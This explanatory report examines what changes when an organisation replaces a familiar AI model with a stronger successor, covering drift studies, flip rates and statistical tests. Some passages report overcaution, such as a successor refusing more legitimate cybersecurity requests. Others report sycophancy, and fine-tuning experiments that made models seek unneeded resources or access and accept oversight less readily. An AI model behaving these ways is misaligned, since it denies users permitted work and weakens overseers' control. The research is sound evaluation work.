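# Replacing a known AI model with a stronger, less-studied successor

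## What is being decided when one model replaces another?

Many organisations build products on an AI language model that another company (the provider) trains and hosts. The provider releases stronger models every few months and withdraws older ones, so each organisation eventually has to replace a model it knows well (the predecessor) with one it knows less well (the successor). The successor is more capable, but some of what the organisation's staff learned about how the predecessor behaves and fails no longer applies.

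A hypothetical company put a customer-support assistant into service in the autumn of 2025. The assistant answers questions about orders and refunds, and it runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. After a year, the staff know which questions it handles well, which refund rule it tends to muddle, and what wording in its instructions keeps its answers short. On September 30, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Anthropic notified developers that Sonnet 4.5 would stop working on November 30 and recommended the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 in its place. The company is a deployer, meaning an organisation that builds a product or process on a model, whether or not it trained the model.

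A model's behaviour comes largely from its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. A model version, or snapshot, is one fixed set of trained weights, and providers usually offer it under a dated name, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. An alias, such as OpenAI's chat-latest, is a name that the provider can point at a different snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to chat-latest on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, each with advice to use other models for production work.

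Pinning means calling one named snapshot, so that the provider's newer versions do not arrive automatically. Anthropic warns organisations that run its coding tool, Claude Code, through cloud platforms that without pinning, an update can break things for their users "without any action on your part". Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation, but these names are not aliases, because according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* the model behind each one stays the same for as long as the name exists. Deprecation is the announcement that a provider will withdraw a model, and retirement, which OpenAI calls shutdown, is the date on which requests to it stop working.

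### Why a successor is not a patch

When programmers patch ordinary software, they change particular lines, so they can read the difference between the two versions and test the parts it affects. Training a successor model produces new weights, and any behaviour may change. Nobody can tell which answers will differ by comparing the two sets of weights. OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for developers, warns that behaviour changes between snapshots as well as between model families.

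Training can unintentionally change a model's behaviour, as happened at OpenAI. According to the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward, a score that steers training towards some answers and away from others. It had designed this reward for one optional personality, called Nerdy. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward was higher for answers with creature words than for answers to the same problem without them.

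The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. But as the habit of mentioning goblins grew during training under the Nerdy instructions, it grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI also found many examples of the habit in GPT-5.5's training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it had the habit too, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to limit it. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count, but a reward could spread a readiness to promise refunds in the same way, and a deployer would find that much harder to spot.

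*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) contrasts hosted models with the older practice of software supply chains, in which developers number, test and deliberately adopt each change to a component. A provider's release notes describe general improvements but do not cover the format or business rules that a particular application depends on. The researchers manually tested seven Claude models on 25 coding prompts. Database and authentication code stayed stable across models, while structured data output changed more. On a prompt with missing data, the older Haiku 3.5 produced the requested output, while several newer models returned it empty, citing security concerns. The trial was small, and an empty answer may be the more careful one, but it would still break a program that expects data. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the predecessor handled correctly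 and the successor gets wrong.

Developers notice some changes at once because their requests fail. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* covers settings that now return errors, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra no longer accepts custom values for temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. A change in how a model explains a refund policy is harder to catch because it produces no error.

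### Four decisions, four parties

"The upgrade" sounds like one event. It usually involves four decisions, and different people make them on different information.

A lab deciding whether to release a successor has to judge whether the model is fit for the public at large, and it mostly does so by comparing it with the predecessor. A model can pass that test and still be wrong for a particular customer. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found it safer overall than Sonnet 4.6. It was better at refusing malicious requests and at resisting attempts to hijack it through planted instructions. In Anthropic's coding tests related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably, but it also turned down more legitimate ones. A firm that sells security software would run into those mistaken refusals every day, while the support company might never see them.

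Retiring the old model is a separate decision from releasing the new one, because a provider can offer both at once. Anthropic, for example, kept Sonnet 4.5 available after releasing three newer Sonnet models. The company says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. It acknowledges that retirement forces users who value a specific model to switch, ends researchers' access for comparative studies, and poses risks to safety and to the welfare of the models. Deployers cannot keep using a model once it is retired, but they get notice of at least 60 days from Anthropic and six months for most OpenAI models.

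The deployer decides whether to switch, and it has three options until the predecessor's retirement date. It can stay with the pinned predecessor, whose behavior it knows, and go without the improvements. It can switch to the replacement that the provider recommends or to another model. Or it can run both for a while, for example by sending copies of real requests to the successor without using its answers (a shadow run), or by giving the successor the simple questions while the predecessor keeps the delicate ones. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before they move live traffic. Running both means paying for, testing and monitoring two systems. The best option depends on how much harm failure or delay would do in the particular business.

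The people who use the finished product seldom decide anything. When OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on July 9, 2026, it noted the change in its *Model Release Notes*, but a person who relies on an app may never read such notes. The support company's customers do not know which model answers them, so they cannot tell that the replies they learned to trust last month now come from a different one.

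### What it takes to know a model well

A model is well-characterized for a given use when people have enough evidence to say how it behaves and fails in that use. This evidence includes test results, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), incident history, and monitoring of live use. It also includes the informal knowledge of the model's quirks that users and staff gain by working with it.

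*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. For the support assistant, the definition of failure has to include inaccurate answers as well as crashes and rude replies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the paper cites, an airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and a company that counted only complaints about tone would have scored that conversation as a success.

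The three researchers also hold that evidence expires when the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change. This applies to the current model as well as its successor. If the support company rewrote the assistant's instructions in June, the assistant's record from before June describes a somewhat different system. A company that kept no logs may feel familiar with its model after a year without having characterized it.

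Predictability is also different from safety. A model is predictable when people can foresee what it will do, including how it will fail. It is safe for a use when its failures are rare and mild enough to accept. An assistant that gives every bereaved customer the same wrong fare rule is predictable, but it harms each of them. Predictability is still useful, because staff who know about the error can send those questions to a human, which they can't do for an error nobody has found.

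Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure predictability and safety separately. Their predictability score tests whether the confidence a model expresses matches how often it succeeds, which is narrower than foreseeing its behavior in general. Their safety score combines how often a model breaks a rule with how much harm results. They leave safety out of their overall average because an average could hide catastrophic behavior in 1% of cases behind good behavior in the other 99%.

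The study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and a simulated airline service desk, with five runs per task. The newest models broke rules much less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common breach. Consistency improved little, and models often failed tasks they had solved on another run. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The service desk had only 26 tasks and a language model judged the breaches, so the exact scores deserve little weight. Even so, the pattern suggests that the support company's new model may well be safer than Sonnet 4.5 but no more predictable.

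### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the assistant has never been caught in a serious failure. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

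Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of operations with no deaths or complications. The paper gives the rule for *n* above 30.

| Clean record | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | At 10,000 conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
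| 3,000 tests of the successor | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | up to 10 failures a day |
| 3,000,000 real uses of the predecessor | 0.0001% (1 in 1,000,000) | up to 1 failure in 100 days |

At that volume, the predecessor would need about ten months to build up its record, which is far larger than any ordinary test suite. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a 3% chance of appearing in 3,000 tests, but it would occur about 30 times in three million conversations.

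The rule rests on assumptions that real records often violate. It treats trials as independent, but if half the customers ask where their parcel is, three million conversations contain far fewer than three million distinct trials. The trials must also represent the use in question. Jones and colleagues point out that real queries may be more likely to produce failures than the queries in a test set. Live traffic is more representative, but only of the past year's customers and products. The failure rate must stay constant too, but it may have shifted if the instructions or the model changed during that period.

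When we rely on a long deployment record, our most important assumption is that someone notices the failures. Harm can go unnoticed in medicine too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking, whenever a study reports no harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed and for how long. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators advise against using the rate of spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

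If customers report only one wrong answer in a thousand, then three million uses without a complaint amount to 3,000 checked trials, and the upper bound on the error rate goes back up to 0.1%. The predecessor's record is then no stronger evidence than 3,000 carefully graded tests. A wrong refund rule that sounds plausible is the kind of failure that customers do not report.

The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate. A company that read the table as a list of rates would conclude that the successor is a thousand times worse, but neither model has failed, and the whole gap comes from the number of trials. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) that upper bounds chosen for caution can backfire when people use them in later decisions. They recommend using all the available information instead. For a successor, that might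 include part of its predecessor's record, if the two models are similar enough.

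## How much does behaviour change from one version to the next?

Behavioural drift is a change in how a model or service responds to the same inputs over time or across versions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early measurement of it that drew wide attention. The researchers put the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models that then powered ChatGPT. The eight tasks included number puzzles, programming, a medical licensing exam and questions that a model ought to decline. The researchers set the temperature low, so the answers varied little by chance.

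| Share of questions on which the model... | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| told prime from composite numbers correctly | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| wrote code that ran as delivered and passed its tests | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| wrote code that passed once the researchers removed any text around it | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| answered a sensitive question directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

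The prime-number task used 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and the prompt included an instruction to think step by step. In March, GPT-4 usually wrote out its steps, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June it skipped the steps and answered in about four characters, nearly always "No". Always answering "No" would score 50% on this task. The instruction had raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but it made almost no difference to the June version's.

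GPT-3.5 improved for a related reason. In June it reasoned before answering, whereas in March it tended to write "No" first and reason afterwards, so it sometimes gave a wrong answer and then reached the right conclusion.

For the programming task, the researchers took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site for coding practice, and asked for only the code. The June version of GPT-4 wrapped its code in the marks that make a chat window display text as code, and LeetCode's automatic judge could not run code with those marks. Once the researchers removed them, the June version did better than the March one.

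### Lost ability or changed habits

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study's first version, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed many readers' conclusion that the study proved GPT-4 had become less capable. They distinguished capability (what a model can do) from behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). A model acquires its capabilities mostly in pre-training, which takes months and which a company does not repeat for the same model. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, happens regularly and can bring out or suppress a capability. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected capability to stay much the same between snapshots while behaviour varied.

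Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the test. The first version of the study had asked only about primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Even when the March version listed the divisors to check, it usually did not carry out the divisions. On this account, the two versions differed in their default guess rather than in their ability to identify primes.

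The figures in the table come from Chen and colleagues' revised study, which added composite numbers and still found a drop. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's result because they left out composites with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts, while the revised study drew its composites at random. About four in five composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could identify many of these as composite in its first steps. It seems to have had a modest skill that the June version did not show with the same prompt, though a different prompt might have brought it back.

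For a deployer, the distinction mainly affects the repair. A new prompt or a few lines of code may fix a successor that has only changed its format, whereas a lost ability may call for another model. Until someone finds the cause, either change does the same damage. An application that ran GPT-4's code as delivered would have gone from working half the time to working one time in ten, even though the code itself had improved. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and point out that finding prompts that suit an application takes a lot of work and that those prompts can stop working when behaviour drifts. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said of the effect in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, "your whole application that you built on top starts misbehaving."

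A very small change in format can make a new version fail where the old one succeeded. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to put a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, it was scored as complying with 99.5% of requests in March and 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer, which counted as a failure. Format changes can also help a deployer. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4's score inside a popular software framework rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In at least some cases, the March version had found the right answer but written it in a form the framework could not read.

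### Counting the answers that get worse

Average accuracy can hide most of the differences between two versions' answers. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

A negative flip is a case that the predecessor got right and the successor gets wrong. Researchers calculate the rate of negative flips in two ways, which can give very different results. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a study of image classifiers, divides the number of flips by the total number of cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of cases that the predecessor got right.

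Suppose the support company from the previous section tests both of its models on 100 customer questions. The predecessor answers 80 correctly and the successor 88. The successor gets 14 questions right that the predecessor got wrong, but gets 6 wrong that the predecessor got right (80 + 14 − 6 = 88). The negative flip rate is therefore 6% of all questions (6/100), or 7.5% of those the predecessor answered correctly (6/80). Multiplying the second figure by the predecessor's accuracy gives the first (7.5% × 0.80 = 6%).

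Nobody could have worked out the 6 from the two averages. With scores of 80 and 88, the successor might have lost no correct answers and gained 8, or lost 12 and gained 20. It cannot have lost more than 12, because it made only 12 mistakes. If one of today's strongest models is the successor and answers 97% of a company's questions correctly, flips can affect at most 3% of them. At 10,000 conversations a day, that is still up to 300.

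### Flip rates in open models

Sheng and Lu measured flips between released models, using five pairs of successive models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, whose weights anyone can download. They tested the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro, and GPQA, which has hard science questions), two of mathematics problems (GSM8K, which has school-level word problems, and the harder MATH) and two of programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP). Each model gave one answer per question, always choosing the most likely next word. The table shows the share of the predecessor's correct answers that the successor got wrong, followed in brackets by the change in overall accuracy in percentage points.

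| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 → 3 | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | Qwen 2 → 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29.3% (+2.1) | 29.1% (−0.6) | 28.3% (+1.8) | 27.4% (+8.2) | 24.7% (+14.2) |
| GPQA | 41.5% (+4.5) | 29.4% (+1.1) | 30.2% (+1.3) | 44.9% (+2.5) | 47.2% (+7.6) |
| GSM8K | 2.6% (+3.1) | 8.1% (+4.8) | 23.6% (+12.7) | 4.2% (+9.2) | 4.9% (+35.6) |
| MATH | 5.2% (+7.5) | 20.0% (+23.6) | 55.2% (+1.8) | 6.1% (+19.6) | 17.7% (+32.0) |
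| HumanEval | 12.0% (+1.2) | 19.8% (+6.1) | 23.3% (+13.0) | 10.4% (+6.1) | 25.4% (+18.3) |
| MBPP | 13.5% (+2.8) | 10.1% (+2.2) | 14.0% (+9.4) | 11.7% (+8.5) | 12.9% (+15.0) |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, and flips occurred in all 30. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy on the 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions rose by 2.1 points, or 63 questions. Qwen 3 missed 365 questions that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly, and correctly answered about 428 that Qwen 2.5 had missed. Flips also occurred when the improvement was large. Gemma 2 scored 14.2 points higher than Gemma 1.1 on MMLU-Pro but missed a quarter of the questions Gemma 1.1 had answered correctly.

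The highest rates are easy to misread. On GPQA, the older models got about 30% of the questions right, and guessing would get 25%. Many of their correct answers were probably luck, and a lucky answer flips easily. Mistral's 55.2% on MATH is a share of only 449 problems that the older version had solved, out of some 5,000, so the flips come to roughly 5% of all cases. GSM8K is closer to the situation of a deployer whose current model already works well. Qwen 2.5 solved 1,196 of the 1,319 problems, and Qwen 3 got 31 of those 1,196 wrong.

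Sheng and Lu treated a sixth pair, Llama 2 and Llama 3, separately. The average gain was 29 points, and Llama 2 had so few correct answers to lose that the estimates are imprecise.

### Predicting which answers will flip

A deployer that could tell which requests were likely to flip could send them to a person or back to the old model. The simplest warning sign would be that the predecessor had been unsure of its answer. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predecessor's confidence scored 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval. On programming tasks, the predecessor had often been as confident in the answers that flipped as in the others.

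The successor's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, and was usually enough on GSM8K. On harder mathematics and on code, adding a comparison of the two models often helped. One comparison, likelihood drift, measures how much more probable the successor's answer is under the successor than under the predecessor. Another averages the difference between the two models' next-word probabilities along the answer. These comparisons improved prediction on MATH for three of the five pairs, and helped most often on code. No signal was best for every task or every pair, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. The results on code are uncertain because HumanEval produced only 10 to 17 flips per pair.

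Those scores also depend on knowing which of the predecessor's answers were right, which a deployer handling live requests does not know. Without that knowledge, the score for the successor's confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63 on MMLU-Pro, probably because low confidence also picks out questions that both models get wrong. The score for likelihood drift sometimes fell less. For the Llama update on MBPP, it went from 0.74 to 0.72.

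The researchers then tried out the fallback itself, sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, in three cases:

- For Qwen 2 to 2.5 on GSM8K, the successor's confidence caught 40.0% of the flips and the comparison signal 26.7%. Falling back on the comparison signal lowered overall accuracy by 0.3 points.
- For Llama 3 to 3.1 on MBPP, the comparison signal caught 30.8% and confidence 15.4%. Accuracy did not change, because the old model spoiled as many answers as it rescued.
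- For Gemma 1.1 to 2 on HumanEval, the comparison signal caught 29.4% and confidence caught none. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points, which is three problems out of 164.

Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a deployer should expect worse results than they reported. The comparison signals also require running both models on every request and reading internal data that providers of hosted models do not expose. A deployer cannot fall back to the predecessor once its provider retires it.

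All the models in the main comparison had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and came out between December 2023 and April 2025. None worked through problems in a reasoning phase before answering; the researchers switched this phase off in Qwen 3. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about a change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5, but the arithmetic of gains and losses applies to any pair of models.

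Other researchers have tried to remove flips through training. According to Sheng and Lu, MUSCLE (Echterhoff and colleagues, 2024) trains a small add-on, called a compatibility adapter, between two model versions. A deployer that hosts an open model could do this itself, but the customer of a hosted model would have to rely on the provider.

### Refusals, opinions and other conduct

Besides accuracy, deployers care about behaviour that can't be checked against an answer key, such as how readily a model refuses, its tone and the moral views it expresses. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 became less willing to answer Chen and colleagues' 100 sensitive questions, while GPT-3.5 became slightly more willing. GPT-4's tone also changed, as its replies to these questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140. In one example, a one-line apology replaced a paragraph explaining the refusal.

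After the same update, GPT-4 gave opinions much less often. It answered 97.6% of 1,506 public opinion poll questions in March and 22.1% in June. A bank would probably welcome that change in its chatbot, but a researcher using the model to simulate survey respondents would have to start again. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all the questions, but 27% of its opinions changed. When the researchers ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March answers and 7.0% of the June answers differed between runs, so chance explains only a small part of the shift.

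Caution can also increase in the wrong place, as it did with Claude Sonnet 5's mistaken refusals on cybersecurity tasks.

Across several releases, conduct scores do not reliably improve. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations from each of four open model families on truthfulness, social bias, recognition of toxic text and refusals. Between adjacent generations, scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 percentage points, compared with the roughly 2.2 points the researchers would expect from sampling noise alone. Scores fell in 19 of the 40 comparisons, whereas accuracy in Sheng and Lu's tests nearly always rose.

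The families also changed in different directions. On the refusal test, Yi models rose from 51.6% to 74.7% over three generations, while Qwen models fell from 74.2% to 63.7%. On a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Yi improved and Gemma fell from 44.8% to 29.7%. Qwen rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies here. Fan and colleagues used adapted versions of most of the benchmarks, limited answers to 64 tokens (roughly 50 words) and scored multiple-choice letters or yes-or-no replies. Some of the swings may therefore reflect how well a model handles the answer format. The refusal test used a yes-or-no question as a stand-in for real refusals, and the models had at most 12 billion parameters. The study is good evidence against assuming that an old score holds for a new model, but weaker evidence that any particular model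 family became less truthful.

### Moral and political judgements

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had judged in earlier research. Most models gave more weight than the Americans did to care and fairness, and less to authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each provider's larger, more capable models differed more from the human answers than its smaller ones did. Because this is partly a comparison of model sizes, it does not show how moral judgements change with each release, but it gives deployers no reason to expect a more capable successor's judgements to be closer to their customers'.

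Political leanings seem to shift between versions without disappearing. *“Turning right”?* (2025) reports more than 3,000 runs of a political compass test on several versions of ChatGPT. Newer versions stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart but moved to the right within it. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) likewise found that political biases in GPT models persisted across updates but changed form.

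Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations* (2026) covers released versions of 14 models. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, lists it among studies that found changes over time, and notes that none of them reports how small a change its method could detect. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), also on Kaplan's list, tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

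Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong, can grow without anyone intending it. Kaplan, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) found that long fine-tuning on harmless instructions made models less resistant to sycophancy.

Kaplan's experiments show that a summary score can hide a change in behaviour. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on subtly harmful medical advice and then asked it questions about seven aspects of its behaviour. The overall share of well-behaved answers fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But the share fell by about 18 points in one area unrelated to medicine, which was whether the model would turn down resources or access that its task did not need.

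The reasoning setting also made a large difference. In a later experiment, Kaplan compared a version trained on three-quarters harmful advice with one trained only on correct advice. Their scores on the same theme differed by 30.4 points with reasoning off, but by only 1.2 points with it on, which was indistinguishable from no change. Kaplan caused these changes deliberately, in small models, so they do not show how often a provider's update has such an effect. They do give deployers a reason to test a successor with the reasoning setting they will use in practice, especially if they plan to shorten or disable reasoning to save money.

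### When the average improves

An average counts every question equally, but a successor's new mistakes may do more harm than the ones it fixes. In the example of the 100 customer questions, the successor fixed 14 mistakes and introduced 6. The company is worse off if each new mistake does more than about 2.3 times (14/6) as much harm as each fixed one did. That could easily happen if the fixed mistakes were about delivery times and the new ones are about refunds.

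The company's precautions are fitted to the predecessor's mistakes, so more wrong answers can reach customers after the switch even if the successor is more accurate. Suppose the company handles 1,000 questions and the predecessor gets 200 wrong. After a year, the staff recognise 150 of those and send them to a person, so 50 wrong answers reach customers. The successor fixes 70% of the predecessor's mistakes, as in the example. If it fixes the same share of the 50, 15 remain. But it also gets wrong 60 questions that the predecessor answered correctly, and the staff have no reason to send those to a person. Now 75 wrong answers reach customers instead of 50, although the model's accuracy has risen from 80% to 88%.

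The result depends on how many of the predecessor's mistakes the staff recognised. If they had recognised none, the number of wrong answers reaching customers would have fallen from 200 to 120. The company can also reduce the 75 by finding the new mistakes and redirecting those questions, which requires comparing the two models question by question.

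## How can a real change be told from noise?

Two runs of an unchanged model give somewhat different results. Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so the same question may get a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. The judge that marks the answers, usually another AI model, also makes mistakes. In the 2023 study of ChatGPT's models, up to 7% of opinion-poll answers differed between two runs of the same version. A deployer that compares a predecessor with its successor has to find out how much of the difference between them is noise.

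On the support company's 100 test questions, the successor fixed 14 mistakes and introduced 6. Both models were right or both were wrong on the other 80, so those questions don't show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 remaining questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Twenty tosses split at least as unevenly as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time. That is above the 5% risk of a false alarm that is usually accepted, so the company has not yet shown that the successor is better. With 400 questions and the same proportions, the split would be 56 to 24, and equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in a thousand comparisons.

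### How many tests a rare failure needs

Changes in the rate of a rare failure take far more testing to detect. Kaplan gives the example of a study in which a model's rate of bad behaviour rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. At 10,000 conversations a day, the support company would send 50 more bad replies daily. In a test with 1,000 replies from each version, however, the rise amounts to 9 bad replies instead of 4. Two 1,000-reply runs of the same model, with a true rate of 0.65%, would differ by five or more bad replies about one time in five.

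The number of replies needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose each version gives *n* independent replies, with bad-reply rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*. To keep false alarms at 5%, an analyst ignores differences smaller than 1.96 standard errors. To catch a real change 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line, which makes 2.80 in total. (Statisticians call the 80% the power of the test.) Setting the difference of 0.005 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

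*n* = 2.80² × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991) / 0.005² ≈ 4,050 replies from each version

Real test sets need more replies than this because the replies are not independent. Kaplan asked each question in several wordings, and the similarity between the answers multiplied the variance of some comparisons by up to three. A factor of three here would raise the requirement to about 12,000 replies. He also points to a well-known evaluation with only eight questions. Even thousands of replies to those questions would provide just eight independent pieces of evidence about how the model behaves on other questions.

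### Checking the test before trusting it

Kaplan's method treats a behavioural test like a laboratory scale, which technicians check against itself and against known weights before they rely on it.

The first step is to ask every version of the model the same questions. Kaplan used 30 questions about self-interest (whether the model turns down resources or access that its task does not need) and 30 about oversight (whether it accepts being stopped or modified), each in six wordings. He added 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. He then subtracted one version's scores from another's question by question, so that it didn't matter if some questions were harder than others. To find the margin of error, he recalculated the result 10,000 times on random selections of questions, keeping all six wordings of a question together so that they didn't count as six separate pieces of evidence.

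He then runs a null test, in which each version answers every question twice. Nothing changes between the two samples, so any difference is noise. Across 40 versions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest. The 95% margin of error excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. A deployer can run the same check on the predecessor with one extra run. If the successor differs from the predecessor by no more than the predecessor's two runs differ from each other, noise is enough to explain it. Moving the unmodified model to another server also shifted its scores by up to about 3 points, so it is safer to test both models at the same time and in the same way.

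This method uses known doses of harmful training data as reference points. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He compared the results with versions trained only on correct answers, because any fine-tuning can change a model. Training Llama on correct medical advice alone cut its refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

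Having the judge mark 600 replies twice separated its noise from the model's. The judge gave the same label both times for 98.5% of the replies. It accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. A deployer would therefore gain more from adding questions than from paying for a better judge. With 30 questions, the self-interest test could reliably detect a shift of about 3 points in a model that gave good answers 95% of the time, and of 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more. Halving those figures would take four times as many questions.

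The judge can also be less capable than the models it grades. If it scores both versions too high by the same amount, the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. But the comparison misses a change that appears only in answers the judge can't check. For example, a judge that hasn't been given the company's refund policy would pass both the predecessor's correct answer and the successor's wrong one.

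When a comparison finds no change, Kaplan reports how large a change could still be there. In one comparison, the share of good answers fell by 4.7 points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 9.2 to a rise of 0.3. The interval includes zero, but the result is also compatible with a fall of 9 points, which a summary of "no significant change" would leave out. When a provider or a company's own staff report that a successor shows no regression, the figure to ask for is the largest fall in the interval.

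### A shift that disappeared when the model reasoned

The doses produced a result that an ordinary test would have missed. The table shows how many percentage points the share of good answers about self-interest moved compared with the version trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama (no reasoning phase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
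| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

When Qwen reasoned before answering, Kaplan detected no change until 90% of the training data was harmful. At 75%, he could show that any shift was at most 3 points. With reasoning switched off, the same trained models shifted further with every increase in the harmful share. The models' medical advice followed the same pattern. When 75% of the training data was harmful, Qwen gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off and 2% with it on.

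Measurements of Qwen's internal activity suggest that training had changed the model all along. A reading associated with power-seeking rose steadily with the dose and reached 71% of its full shift at the 75% dose. At that dose, just 256 tokens of reasoning (about 200 words) reduced the shift in the model's answers from 21 points to 5. Kaplan also checked whether the model was reasoning its way to a selfish conclusion and then hiding it, and found this in under 2% of replies. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mostly changed how the model answers when it does not reason.

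The experiment used small models, drift that Kaplan caused himself, and mostly a single training run for each dose. A deployer can copy most of the procedure, since it needs only questions and answers, but has no reason to expect a provider's update to cause shifts of the same size.

### One score for many traits

In Kaplan's first trial, self-interest fell by about 18 points while the overall score barely moved. If seven traits count equally and one falls by 18 points while the others stay the same, the average falls by only 18/7, or about 2.6 points, which is less than the trial's margin of error of about 5 points either way.

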